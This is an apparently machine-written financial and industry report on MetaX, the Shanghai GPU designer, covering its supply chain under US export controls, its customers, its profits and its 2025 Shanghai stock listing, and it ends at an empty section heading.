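# MetaX, the Shanghai GPU maker: chips, suppliers, customers and stock-market listing

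## Who makes its chips and memory, and how do US export controls reach it?

MetaX Integrated Circuits is a Shanghai company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and are now the main hardware for training and running AI models. Chen Weiliang, Peng Li and Yang Jian, three former engineers at the American chip maker AMD, founded it in 2020. Its main products are the C500 and the newer C600, which can both train and run AI models. Since December 2025 its shares have traded on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies.

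MetaX is a fabless company, meaning it designs its chips and pays other firms to manufacture, package and test them. US export controls can therefore hurt MetaX without naming it, because a rule that restricts its foundry or memory supplier has much the same effect as one aimed at MetaX. The extent of the harm depends on who those suppliers are, and MetaX does not disclose the names of the most important ones.

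### From design software to finished board

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a GPU's circuits and check them before manufacture. MetaX designs its own computing cores but buys some interface IP, ready-made circuit blocks that handle the chip's external connections. The company acknowledged in its draft prospectus of June 2025, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, that its EDA tools and some of this interface IP ultimately come from overseas vendors, which it did not name. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the EDA market. Washington can quickly restrict EDA sales to China, as it did in late May 2025, when the Commerce Department demanded licences for them. It dropped the demand in early July.

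A foundry prints the finished design onto silicon wafers. MetaX separately buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. A packaging house mounts the processor and memory on a shared base, and another contractor attaches the package to a board. MetaX disclosed that some of its production contractors between 2022 and March 2025 were overseas firms. The prospectus counts Taiwan as overseas. MetaX paid its overseas suppliers mainly in dollars, and lost 18.7 million yuan on exchange rates in 2024.

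The last production steps happen in mainland China. Huanhong Electronics, in Kunshan near Shanghai, sells MetaX outsourced processing and electronic components, which is consistent with board assembly. For customers who want a complete server, MetaX buys the remaining hardware and installs its boards. Wansi Information Technology of Shanghai probably supplies that hardware, since its sales to MetaX are listed as "hardware and accessories".

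MetaX discloses both of those names, but it identifies its suppliers of wafers, memory and some of the processing only by letter. The table shows how much each main supplier sold to MetaX, in millions of yuan, and that supplier's share of MetaX's total purchases. A dash means the supplier was outside the top five in that period.

| Supplier and goods | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
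| Company A: HBM | 8.0 (44.28%) | 63.6 (34.32%) | 326.8 (29.88%) | 92.1 (45.83%) |
| Company D: wafers, processing | – | 56.7 (30.58%) | 398.0 (36.39%) | – |
| Company E: wafers, processing | 7.6 (41.86%) | 36.5 (19.69%) | – | – |
| Company C: wafers, processing | – | – | – | 15.3 (7.62%) |
| Company B: processing | – | – | 59.2 (5.41%) | 17.6 (8.76%) |
| Wansi: hardware, accessories | – | 13.5 (7.29%) | 142.6 (13.03%) | 50.0 (24.88%) |
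| Huanhong: processing, components | – | 5.8 (3.14%) | 72.1 (6.59%) | 13.6 (6.78%) |

### What the letters give away

Company A is the only HBM seller in the table in every period, so MetaX effectively had one source for its scarcest component. Because MetaX also acknowledges that its HBM ultimately comes from abroad, Company A must be either a foreign memory maker or a trader reselling foreign-made memory.

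MetaX does not say which wafer supplier made which chip, but the timing of sales suggests that Company E made the N100, MetaX's first chip, and Company D made the C500. Company E sold to MetaX in 2022 and 2023, when the N100 was being brought into production. Company D's sales rose sharply in 2024, the year the C500 went on sale in volume.

Company D dropped out of the top five in the first quarter of 2025. It may still have supplied MetaX, but purchases from all suppliers outside the top five were only 6.13% of the total, or roughly 12 million yuan. Even if Company D received all of that, its sales to MetaX were about 88% below their 2024 quarterly average. MetaX sold 314 million yuan of C500-series products in the same quarter, so it must have been drawing largely on wafers it already had. Company A's share jumped to 45.83%, mostly because the total no longer included large purchases from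 Company D. Company A's own sales to MetaX were only about 13% above their 2024 quarterly average.

Company D was probably the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. TSMC cut off Chinese designers of AI chips in November 2024, and Company D dropped out in the next quarter. Reuters had reported in June 2024 that MetaX was a TSMC customer. According to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China's AI Chip Leaders Ride IPO Wave Amid Drive for Tech Self-Sufficiency* (2025), US sanctions that November stopped C500 orders at the original foundry. That summary also gives MetaX the Chinese name of a different company, so it deserves little weight on its own. MetaX almost certainly lost a main wafer source suddenly, but TSMC's name is inferred, and Company D could instead be a design-services firm that bought TSMC wafers on MetaX's behalf.

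### Is MetaX on the Entity List?

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence. In October 2023, the department added two of MetaX's rivals, Biren in Shanghai and Moore Threads in Beijing. For both, it also extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories make with American tools and software, which every advanced foundry uses. A company under this rule therefore loses its foundry even for slow chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the listing as blocking Moore Threads from TSMC's factories.

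The evidence suggests that MetaX is not on the US Entity List. The risk warnings it gave in June 2025 and those in *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), its report for the first half of 2026, don't mention a designation, which would be a very odd thing to leave out of a warning to investors. Its purchases also suggest that it was not listed, because if Company D was a foreign foundry, it could hardly have sold MetaX seven times as much in 2024 as in 2023 had MetaX joined Biren and Moore Threads on the list. But a company's silence is only indirect evidence. The authoritative source is the list itself, as the Federal Register publishes it, and the Commerce Department can add a parent company or any of its subsidiaries at short notice.

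### How the rules catch an unlisted designer

Being off the list offers limited protection, because separate rules restrict chips by what they can do. The Commerce Department issued the main ones on 7 October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2024) advised clients that these rules treat Hong Kong and Macau much like the mainland but do not cover Taiwan as a destination. MetaX has subsidiaries in Hong Kong and Macau, but buying through either would change little.

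The 2023 version of the rule measures a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit is 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second (300 × 16). Another test divides total processing performance by the chip's area, so that designers cannot avoid the rule by splitting the same computing power across several small chips. Because the rule also covers chips made abroad with American technology, a Taiwanese foundry needs a licence to deliver chips that exceed the limits to a mainland customer, whether or not that customer is on the US Entity List.

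MetaX first responded to the US rules by designing a weaker chip. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the company had given TSMC the design, the C280, in late 2023 in order to comply. It is unclear how many C280s MetaX sold. The company lists only the C500 and C600 series among its chips for both training and running AI models, so any C280 sales are either included in the C500 figures or not reported. If Company D was TSMC, complying with the limits gave MetaX about another year of supply, during which it bought 398 million yuan of wafers and processing.

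In 2024, Washington changed how it enforced its chip export controls after a TSMC-made chip turned up inside a processor from Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. The Commerce Department sent TSMC what Li (2024), in *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China*, calls an "is informed" directive, a letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. According to All About Industries' *TSMC suspends chip deliveries under 7nm to China* (2024), the letter invoked the existing restrictions on AI accelerators and GPUs at 7 nanometres or finer.

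Reports differ slightly on how broad the halt was. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Halt 7nm and Below Chip Shipments* (2024) relays a Chinese report that TSMC emailed all its AI-chip customers in China to announce a halt from 11 November. Caixin's *TSMC Suspends Shipments of More Advanced Chips to Mainland Clients, Sources Say* (2024) describes a temporary halt covering "some" AI chips. Trivium China's *TSMC stops shipments to mainland AI chip firms* (2024) notes that phone and car chips were exempt. None of these reports mentions MetaX. But its main product was an AI GPU made on an advanced process, so it was the kind of customer the email concerned, and a carefully weakened design no longer offered much protection.

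Two published rules then made the restrictions permanent. In December 2024 the Commerce Department put export controls on HBM itself, whether made in America or abroad, with a threshold low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production. In January 2025 it required foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer was a restricted AI processor, unless a party approved by the US government could show otherwise. The realistic way for a mainland designer to overcome that presumption was to have an approved packaging firm attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion in Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020.

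The supplier table shows that Company A sold MetaX 92 million yuan of HBM in the first quarter of 2025, after the US export control on HBM had taken effect. MetaX may have been recording purchases of memory that had entered China earlier, or buying from a trader's stock inside the country. The HBM may also have been sold under a licence or come from a Chinese source. The prospectus does not include enough detail to tell which, but MetaX did state there that US policy was restricting its access to advanced foundries and HBM.

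### Paying early and filling the warehouse

MetaX described its 2024 purchasing as strategic stockpiling in response to geopolitics, and its balance sheet shows the buildup. Inventory rose from 187 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 868 million a year later. Over the same period, prepayments to suppliers for undelivered goods rose from 331 million to 890 million. By March 2025 they had reached 1,107 million, slightly more than MetaX's total purchases in 2024.

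The stockpile partly explains how MetaX kept selling C500s after November 2024, but the company must also have received new supplies. The goods it sold in the first halves of 2025 and 2026 cost it 968 million yuan in total, more than the stock it held at the end of 2024, even without counting the second half of 2025. Yet its inventory grew to 1,432 million yuan by June 2026, about fifteen months' worth at that year's rate of sale. Some of the added cost will be memory, assembly and servers, and these figures don't show whether MetaX also received new C500 wafers.

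MetaX's prepayments fell to 834 million yuan at the end of 2025, then rose to 2,196 million by June 2026. The company attributes the large balance to growing demand for materials, industry custom, purchasing cycles and the international situation. The increase also coincided with the start of mass production of the C600, the successor to the C500, so MetaX may have prepaid to reserve scarce capacity for the new chip. This is a guess, but it fits the timing better than general growth does, since revenue rose by only 45% on the year before.

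Both halves of this strategy carry risks besides tying up cash. In 2024 MetaX wrote off 92 million yuan of inventory, mainly parts and products for the N100, which it had stopped making. In 2025 and again in 2026, it warned that suppliers it had prepaid might fail to deliver or might delay delivery "further", which suggests that some were already late.

### How Chinese is the C600?

The C600 is MetaX's long-term solution. The company sent the design for its first trial production (tape-out) in October 2024, a month before TSMC's halt, which supports its statement that it began preparing a Chinese supply chain early. MetaX unveiled the C600 in July 2025 as its first product made with an "all-domestic process" (全国产工艺) and dates mass production to May 2026.

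In the management discussion of its 2026 report, MetaX names no foundry for the chip and gives neither yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) nor capacity. SMIC, the largest mainland foundry, is the obvious candidate. In November 2024, Li named SMIC and Samsung as firms that might pick up the orders TSMC was dropping, and Samsung would not count as domestic. Company C may be the foundry, though the evidence is only suggestive. It first appears in the supplier table in early 2025 with 15 million yuan of wafers and processing, which would suit trial runs better than volume production.

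MetaX writes that good design of its own circuits lets it avoid depending on the most advanced manufacturing and make up for the performance it loses by using older process technology. This suggests that MetaX lacks access to leading-edge production.

The all-Chinese description looks weakest on memory. Read literally, it covers only the manufacturing process, so a chip made in China could still use Korean memory. According to the summary attached to the December 2025 Caixin report, the C600 uses HBM3e, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sold in volume that year. If that detail is right, the first C600s used foreign memory, presumably from stock. MetaX itself reports only "certain breakthroughs" in domestic wafer manufacturing, packaging, memory, EDA and IP, and promises to keep cultivating Chinese suppliers, which suggests that its domestic supply chain is still incomplete.

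Two state evaluation centres passed the C600 in a joint security and reliability assessment in 2026. This is the closest thing to an outside check, but MetaX does not report what the assessors found about the origin of the parts. US controls could still affect a fully Chinese production line. As Han Kun explains, the rules also restrict Americans from supporting chip manufacturing in China, and other controls cover the machines that Chinese foundries use. Those foundries also serve Huawei and most of MetaX's domestic rivals. The C600 had been in mass production for only weeks at the end of June 2026, so the half-year figures could not yet show whether MetaX would get enough chips.

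MetaX has become more guarded about its supply restrictions and foreign-made goods. In June 2025 it warned investors of restrictions on "advanced-process" foundry work and on HBM, and it identified HBM, EDA tools and interface IP as goods of foreign origin. A year later it still reported restrictions on advanced foundry work, so whatever Washington had changed in the meantime had not lifted them. But MetaX had replaced "HBM" with "raw materials" and removed the sentence about foreign origins. It had made the same change to its warning on prepayments, which had specified wafers and HBM, and had dropped HBM from the glossary.

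MetaX probably leaves its memory supplier unnamed out of caution, since identifying any supplier, foreign or Chinese, would make it an easier target for the next US rule. The omission could also mean that MetaX has found Chinese memory, but this seems less likely because the company heavily advertises the C600's domestic process and would be expected to advertise domestic memory too.

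## Who buys its chips, and does it make money?

Most of MetaX's chips go to data centres. Some of these centres are state-backed public computing platforms, and others belong to telecom operators or commercial firms that rent out computing power. Its chips run in centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Changsha and Hong Kong. MetaX also hopes to supply internet companies and six industries, including finance, health care and energy.

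The company that pays MetaX is often not the one that runs the chips. MetaX sells single boards, finished servers and whole clusters of servers, some directly, through tenders and negotiation, and others through distributors. Server makers such as H3C also act as intermediaries, since they build machines around other companies' chips.

In the first half of 2026 MetaX signed an agreement with the Shanghai branch of China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator, and worked with Yungongchang (云工场) on a large cluster in Wuxi. Tsinghua University and other institutions used about a thousand MetaX GPUs to train a model of magnetic materials. The research is evidence of real use, but a "strategic cooperation" agreement is not an order, and MetaX gives no amounts for these deals. None of the partnerships it describes is with one of China's big internet companies, which are among the country's largest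 buyers of AI chips. MetaX's rival Moore Threads lists internet and cloud companies first among its customers, according to 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026).

By the end of March 2025, MetaX had sold more than 25,000 GPUs. Its total revenue up to then was about 1.1 billion yuan, or roughly 44,000 yuan per GPU, including the servers and other hardware sold with some of them. MetaX attributes its later growth to much higher shipments but does not say how many GPUs it shipped. At the same average price, its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would equal sales of about 64,000 GPUs. The true number could well be lower, because the newer C600 presumably costs more.

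### A few large customers

MetaX depends on a few customers. According to its prospectus, the top five accounted for 71.09% of revenue in 2024 and 88.35% in the first quarter of 2025. H3C was the largest in 2024, at 20.35% of revenue, or about 151 million yuan. In the first quarter of 2025, more than two-thirds of revenue came from two companies: Chaoxun Communication, a telecoms-services company listed in Shanghai (39.95%), and Shanghai Yuanlu Jiajia Information Technology (28.39%).

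Some customer concentration is normal for a young chip company, since one data-centre order can make up most of a quarter's sales. Yuanlu Jiajia is a more awkward case because it appears to have owned MetaX shares. Its name is in the prospectus, in a long list of venture funds and other investors. Its stake was probably small, because it isn't on the much shorter list of investors in MetaX's 2026 half-year report.

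A sale to a shareholder is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unconnected user, because the shareholder also benefits from the higher revenue, which makes the company easier to list and raises the value of its shares. This doesn't show that anything was wrong with Yuanlu Jiajia's purchases, which may have met a real need.

Sales to resellers have a different weakness, because MetaX can book the revenue while the boards are still in the reseller's warehouse. It records revenue from boards and servers once the customer has signed for them, and waits for the customer to accept the working system only when a cluster needs installation. If the reseller can't find users for the boards, the problem appears later, as smaller orders or late payment.

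Some customers seem to be paying late. At the end of June 2026 customers owed MetaX 1,031 million yuan before provisions for bad debts. Of this, 233 million had been outstanding for more than a year, up from 19 million six months earlier. These old debts come from sales between July 2024 and June 2025, a period that includes the quarter dominated by Chaoxun and Yuanlu Jiajia.

MetaX doesn't name its debtors, but the amounts it sets aside for bad debts show that its largest debtors owe most of the old debt. It sets aside 1% of debts less than three months old, 5% of those between three months and a year old, and 20% of those between one and two years old. Its five largest debtors owed 621 million yuan, and MetaX had set aside 49 million against that. At those rates, the five must have owed at least 186 million of the 233 million yuan of old debt. Public projects in China often pay slowly,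 so MetaX may still collect most of this money.

### Why Chinese buyers want domestic chips

Demand for MetaX's chips depends heavily on which foreign chips its customers can buy. US rules have kept Nvidia's strongest chips out of China since 2022. Washington has at times allowed sales of weaker ones, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more capable chip, to approved Chinese customers. But Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. MetaX already serves buyers of this kind.

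US controls were still helping Chinese suppliers in late 2026. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, attributes China's faster move to its own chips to surging demand for computing power and tighter US controls. MetaX gives a similar explanation and calls this a golden period for Chinese AI chip companies. But the controls also help all of its domestic rivals, so they don't give buyers a reason to choose MetaX over Huawei or Cambricon.

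The security and reliability assessment that the C600 passed in 2026 could matter more for state orders. Since the end of 2023, Chinese procurement standards have directed government bodies towards computers whose processors and operating systems have passed such an assessment. The scheme began with ordinary processors, and it is unclear how strictly agencies apply it to AI chips. Passing should make the C600 easier for cautious state buyers to choose, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy it, and competing chips can pass too.

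Even with this help, MetaX has a very small share of China's AI chip market. The usual estimate for 2024 is about 1%, but the figure depends on how the market is measured. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which MetaX cites, puts the market at 303.9 billion yuan in 2025, after average growth of 77.9% a year since 2021. At that rate, the market would have been about 171 billion yuan in 2024, and MetaX's revenue of 743 million yuan would be 0.4% of it. The 1% estimate is probably based on the number of chips rather than their value, or on a narrower definition of the market.

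MetaX's market share by value seems to be rising. Frost & Sullivan's forecast implies a market of roughly 430 billion yuan in 2026. If MetaX's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third-quarter revenue, its total for the year will be about 4.3 billion yuan, or 1% of that market.

### Growth and losses

MetaX had almost no revenue until the C500 went on sale in volume in 2024. The table shows revenue, research spending and net profit in millions of yuan.

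| Period | Revenue | Research spending | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.4 | 648 | −777 |
| 2023 | 53 | 699 | −871 |
| 2024 | 743 | 901 | −1,409 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 915 | 455 | −186 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 1,324 | 525 | 612 |

Research is the main reason for the losses. In 2024 MetaX spent more on research alone than it earned in revenue. In the first half of 2026 research spending was 39.65% of revenue, down from 49.76% a year earlier, although MetaX had hired about a hundred more researchers. The company deducts all of it from profit immediately. Some firms treat part of their research spending as an asset and spread the cost over several years, which makes early losses look smaller.

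MetaX's sales have grown unevenly. Revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about 1,236 million yuan, two-thirds more than in all of 2024, but only 321 million of that came in the third quarter. The company lost 346 million yuan over those nine months, according to 万 in *GPU出货量显著提升，沐曦股份Q3营收同比大增367.12%，净利润同比扭亏为盈*.

### How a loss became a profit of 612 million yuan

MetaX's reported profit for the first half of 2026 came from the stock market. Chinese companies also publish an adjusted profit that leaves out one-off items, and on that measure MetaX lost 49 million yuan.

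| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reported net profit | 612 |
| Take out gains on financial assets | −926 |
| Take out subsidies and gains on equipment sales | −10 |
| Put back other one-off costs | +53 |
| Put back the tax on all these items | +222 |
| Adjusted profit | −49 |

Of the 926 million yuan, 887 million was a rise in the value of investments MetaX still held. The company's report marks this gain as unsustainable. Nearly all of the gain came from one shareholding, which MetaX did not own at the start of the year and valued at 994 million yuan by the end of June.

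*沐曦股份半年报：背后的“财务幻术”？* (后厂村, 2026), a commentary on the half-year report, traces the holding to Muxi Shuzhi (沐曦数智), a subsidiary that MetaX set up in 2026. Muxi Shuzhi had no revenue but made an operating profit of 884 million yuan. The commentary adds that MetaX valued the shares at a quoted market price, which means they are shares in a listed company, and that almost all of the gain arose between April and June.

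The accounts also show what MetaX paid for the shares. It spent 181.8 million yuan on stakes in other companies during the half-year, and subtracting the smaller stakes that it lists separately leaves 109,999,984 yuan. The shares were worth 884 million yuan more than that in June, a gain almost exactly equal to Muxi Shuzhi's operating profit. MetaX's stake had therefore risen to about nine times its cost within months.

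MetaX doesn't name the company in its discussion of investments, and it marks the section on securities holdings "not applicable". It paid a few yuan less than 110 million for the shares, as a buyer would if it spent a budget of that size on whole shares at a fixed price. This suggests that MetaX was allocated the shares in an offering, perhaps an initial one, since a ninefold rise in a few months is much more common after a new listing. In October 2026 MetaX attributed its profit partly to investments in companies along its supply chain, so the unnamed company may be a supplier or partner.

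The chip business itself came close to breaking even. MetaX spent 566 million yuan to produce the goods it sold for 1,324 million, which left a gross profit of 757 million, or 57% of revenue. Research, sales and administration cost 804 million, resulting in a loss of 47 million, almost the same as the adjusted figure.

### The third quarter of 2026

On these figures, with a gross margin of 57% and running costs of about 400 million yuan a quarter, MetaX needs quarterly revenue of around 700 million yuan to break even. It fell short in the first quarter of 2026, with 562 million, and passed that level in the second, with 762 million. In the third, revenue nearly doubled to 1,500 million and adjusted profit reached 308 million. According to 第一财经's *沐曦股份：前三季度营收28.24亿元，同比增长128.45%* (2026), this was the second quarter in a row with an adjusted profit.

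This is much better evidence of a working business than the half-year profit was. The 367% increase on a year earlier overstates MetaX's growth, because the third quarter of 2025 was so weak, but revenue also exceeded the previous two quarters combined. The jump followed the start of C600 mass production in May, so the new chip may already be selling in volume. That would be unusually fast. 魏 (2026), in *沐曦股份下周解禁68亿，机构大幅浮盈，会否重演摩尔线程解禁日表现？*, expected a new chip to take one to two years to bring in steady revenue, because customers first test it at length and adapt their software.

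Reported net profit, by contrast, fell to 27 million yuan. 凤凰网's *财报揭秘室｜沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026) calculates that MetaX's financial assets lost 383 million in the quarter, after gaining 926 million in the first half. The company lost 71 million before tax, and its small net profit probably came from cancelling part of the tax it had set aside on the earlier gain. As long as MetaX keeps the shares, its reported profit will be a poor guide to how well its chips are selling.

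A staff share plan that MetaX announced in October 2026 sets a revenue target of 6 billion yuan for 2027. 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026) describes the target as 1.6 times MetaX's 2026 revenue, assuming the year continues at the average pace of its first nine months. But MetaX would reach the target if it matched its latest quarter's revenue for four quarters, so the target requires little growth beyond that level.

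### Profit without cash

MetaX's adjusted profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 259 million yuan, but its operations used 1,338 million in cash. It collected 2,673 million from customers, paid 2,586 million for goods and services, and paid its staff 840 million. Most of the gap between profit and cash flow comes from prepayments to suppliers, which grew by almost 1.5 billion yuan over the period. Net receivables also grew, from 726 million to 1,422 million.

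Customers are still paying for most of what they buy. If MetaX's sales carried the standard 13% value-added tax, it received payments equal to about 84% of what it billed in those nine months. Its operating cash outflow was also much smaller in the third quarter than in the first half, at only 41 million yuan despite record sales.

Money from the stock-market listing covers the shortfall for now. MetaX's cash fell from 6,721 million yuan at the start of 2026 to 3,875 million in September, partly because it moved money into other investments. In June it also held 3,357 million yuan of wealth-management products, short-term investments that Chinese banks and brokers sell. It could fund an outflow of this size for several years if its suppliers deliver what it has already paid for.

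### How its rivals are doing

Moore Threads is the closest comparison, because it also designs GPUs and listed on the STAR Market in the same month. Its third-quarter revenue was 1,552 million yuan, slightly more than MetaX's, and its net profit of 49 million was also higher. However, its adjusted profit was only 20 million, according to 财经网's *摩尔线程发布2026年三季报* (2026), while MetaX's was 308 million. MetaX's chip business was more profitable that quarter, but a loss on shares reduced its reported profit.

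Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs specialised AI processors, is well ahead of both. It made a net profit of 1,404 million yuan on revenue of 3,531 million in the same quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*. Its profit was about 40% of revenue, compared with 21% for MetaX on the adjusted measure. Biren is harder to compare because it is listed in Hong Kong, where companies have to publish results only twice a year. Its revenue in 2024 was about 337 million yuan, less than half of MetaX's.

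## Who financed MetaX, and why did its shares rise 693% in a day?

Private investors provided most of MetaX's funding. They put in about 11.4 billion yuan from 2022 to March 2025, while the stock-market offering in December 2025 raised 4.2 billion. The last private investors to buy in valued the company at 21 billion yuan, and nine months later it was worth 332 billion at the end of its first day of trading.

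### Private money

Chen Weiliang and a partnership he runs set up MetaX in September 2020 with a registered capital of 2.8 million yuan. In August 2021 the company raised about 1 billion yuan in a round led by two state funds. These were almost certainly the China Structural Reform Fund, which invests in the restructuring of state companies, and the China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator helped to set up. By the start of 2022 they held 4.6% and 1.4% of MetaX. The venture firms Sequoia China (8.2%), Matrix Partners China (5.5%) and Lightspeed (2.3%) had also invested, and Chen still controlled 54%.

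The table shows the later funding rounds, calculated from the share numbers and prices MetaX disclosed. In March 2025 the company turned each old share into about 24 new ones, so the prices are adjusted to match the shares it later listed.

| Registered | Raised (million yuan) | Price per share (yuan) | Value afterwards (billion yuan) | Investors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2022 | 508 | 44.6 | 7.3 | Chaos Investment, Matrix, China Internet Investment Fund |
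| Feb and Apr 2023 | 374 | 44.6 | 7.7 | Regional funds |
| Dec 2023 | 840 | 44.6 and 51.8 | 9.8 | Hangzhou funds, Matrix, Chaos |
| Aug 2024 | 1,013 | 51.8 | 10.9 | Pudong's fund, China Internet Investment Fund |
| Feb 2025 | 1,395 | 51.8 | 12.2 | Ge Weidong, Matrix, a Mianyang fund |
| Mar 2025 | 7,221 | 58.5 | 21.1 | Ge Weidong, Chaos, Sequoia, Matrix, China Life |

The share price rose only 31% in two and a half years. Most of the jump in MetaX's value in March 2025 came from new cash. The company was worth 13.9 billion yuan before 67 investors added 7.2 billion. They included the drinks company Wahaha and the clothing company Septwolves. MetaX applied to list three months later, and some of the investors were probably more interested in the listing than in GPUs.

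Formally, MetaX had one state shareholder on the eve of the offering, the China Structural Reform Fund, with 1.96%. That understates the government's part, because many of the other funds manage public money. The fund of Pudong, the Shanghai district where MetaX is based, supplied 500 million yuan, half of the August 2024 round. (Yuanlu Jiajia, the shareholder that was also a large customer, put 40 million into the same round and bought another 20 million yuan's worth from Chen himself.)

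Some of the local money came with conditions. In 2024 MetaX promised a development zone in Yinchuan, in north-western China, that it would open a subsidiary there and meet investment and tax targets, or else buy back the stake that the zone held through a fund. It made a similar deal with the Mianyang fund. Such terms probably help explain why a company with fewer than 900 staff had subsidiaries in more than a dozen places. Both promises lapsed before MetaX applied to list.

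Investors had the right to sell their shares back to MetaX or to Chen and his co-founders, Peng Li and Yang Jian. MetaX's obligation to buy the shares ended permanently, but the founders' obligation was only suspended and would have resumed if the listing had failed.

By then Chen controlled 22.94% of the votes, through his own shares and two partnerships that also hold employees' shares. The next largest holder was Ge Weidong, a well-known futures trader, with 7.48% held personally and through his company, Chaos Investment. Matrix held 5.13%.

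### The offering

MetaX began trading 170 days after the exchange accepted its application at the end of June 2025, according to Xu in *China's MetaX debuts as homegrown GPU makers rush to market*. The exchange's listing committee approved the application on 24 October, and the securities regulator's registration is dated 12 November. MetaX sold 40.1 million new shares, a tenth of the total after the offering, at 104.66 yuan each. No existing shareholder sold shares in the offering.

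MetaX had planned to spend 3.9 billion yuan of the proceeds on three projects. The largest was its general-purpose GPU, with 1,618 million for the third generation, presumably the successor to the C600, and 841 million for the second. Another 453 million was for chips that only run AI models, and 991 million was for research into GPUs for new uses.

MetaX listed under a standard that requires an expected value of 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest year. It chose this standard in its draft prospectus and confirmed it in an announcement the day before trading began. Its 2024 revenue was more than double the minimum. Some press accounts misdescribe the rule. Qin (2025), in *Chinese AI Chip Startup MetaX Leaps in Trading Debut*, writes that MetaX used a reopened route for unprofitable companies, open even to those with no revenue if they are worth at least 40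 billion yuan. That route exists, but its threshold is 4 billion yuan, and MetaX didn't use it. The confusion may come from the STAR Market's "growth tier", where the exchange places every newly listed company that is still making losses, whichever standard it used.

### 17 December 2025

The shares opened at 700 yuan. By mid-morning they had reached about 895, a rise of 755%, according to Dou (2025), in *Chinese AI Chipmaker MetaX Skyrockets in Shanghai Stock Market Debut*. They closed at 829.90. At that price, an ordinary investor with the smallest allotment, 500 shares, had a paper gain of 362,620 yuan. Ge had bought shares in his own name for 800 million yuan that February and March. They were now worth 11.9 billion, though he could not yet sell them.

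After the offering, MetaX had 400.1 million shares, worth 41.9 billion yuan at the offer price (56 times its 2024 revenue) and 332 billion yuan at the first day's close (447 times).

MetaX compared itself with six other chip companies, whose shares traded at an average of 127 times 2024 revenue on 2 December. Without Cambricon, which traded at 477 times, the average was 57, almost exactly the multiple at which MetaX sold its shares. Nvidia, one of the remaining five, traded at 33.5 times. In one day, MetaX's multiple rose nearly to that of Cambricon, which was already profitable.

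### Why the price rose so far

The best single explanation is the stock-market debut of Moore Threads, another loss-making Chinese GPU company. On 2 December, institutions submitted the bids that set MetaX's offer price. Moore Threads began trading on 5 December and closed 425% above its own offer price. This showed investors what the market would pay for such a company, but too late for MetaX to raise its offer price.

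The two companies' values on 17 December support this. Moore Threads' share price had fallen to 714.80 yuan, which put the company's value at about 335 billion yuan, down from just over 380 billion on 12 December. MetaX closed at 332 billion. Buyers seem to have priced MetaX to match Moore Threads. MetaX's percentage rise was larger mainly because it started from a lower value, 42 billion yuan against about 54 billion for Moore Threads.

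Both started so low because companies listing in Shanghai customarily price their shares below what the market is likely to pay. They do this partly because regulators discourage high offer prices. MetaX's price was 79% higher than private investors had paid in March, so it was low only by the standards of listed chip companies. The custom is expensive for the issuer. At the closing price of 829.90 yuan, the 40.1 million new shares were worth 29 billion yuan more than MetaX received for them, although it could hardly have sold that many at that price.

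Only 18.1 million MetaX shares, or 4.5% of the total, could be traded on the first day. They were worth 15 billion yuan at the close. Existing shareholders could not sell for at least a year, and neither could the offering's strategic investors, which included the state's national AI fund and companies belonging to China Telecom and Meituan. Institutions also had to keep part of what they bought. Trading in the few available shares therefore set the price for all of them, and the other holders could not sell as it rose. Short-selling would also have been difficult, because short-sellers must first borrow shares and China had banned the lending of locked-up shares in 2024.

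The STAR Market normally limits price moves to 20% a day, but not during a new share's first five trading days. This exemption explains the speed of the rise better than its size. Under the limit, the shares would have needed at least twelve trading days to reach 829.90 yuan, giving buyers more time to reconsider.

The very high figures for retail demand mean less than they seem to. MetaX reported that 0.0335% of online applications succeeded, which means investors applied for about 2,986 times the shares available. Other reports say more than 4,000 times. The figures probably differ because the exchange's rules move shares from institutions to the public when online demand is very high. The larger figure would then compare applications with the original public allotment, and the smaller one with the allotment after the transfer. If the transfer increased the public allotment by half, applications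 for 2,986 times the final allotment would equal about 4,480 times the original one.

Applicants pay only if they win shares, and new shares usually jump, so nearly everyone eligible applies. Neither number therefore measures money people were ready to spend. The institutions' bids were just as inflated, at 57.2 billion shares, which would have cost 6 trillion yuan.

Expected growth gave investors a reason to value MetaX highly, but it can't explain the gap between the price institutions bid and the market price two weeks later, because the institutions already knew the forecast when they bid. 华金证券's *沐曦股份（688802.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2025), a broker's note published the day before the bidding, reports management's forecast that 2025 revenue would rise by between 102% and 166%. In its annual report, MetaX (2026) gave growth of 121%, towards the lower end of that range, and a loss of 789 million yuan,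 slightly worse than management had predicted.

### Biren's smaller rise in Hong Kong

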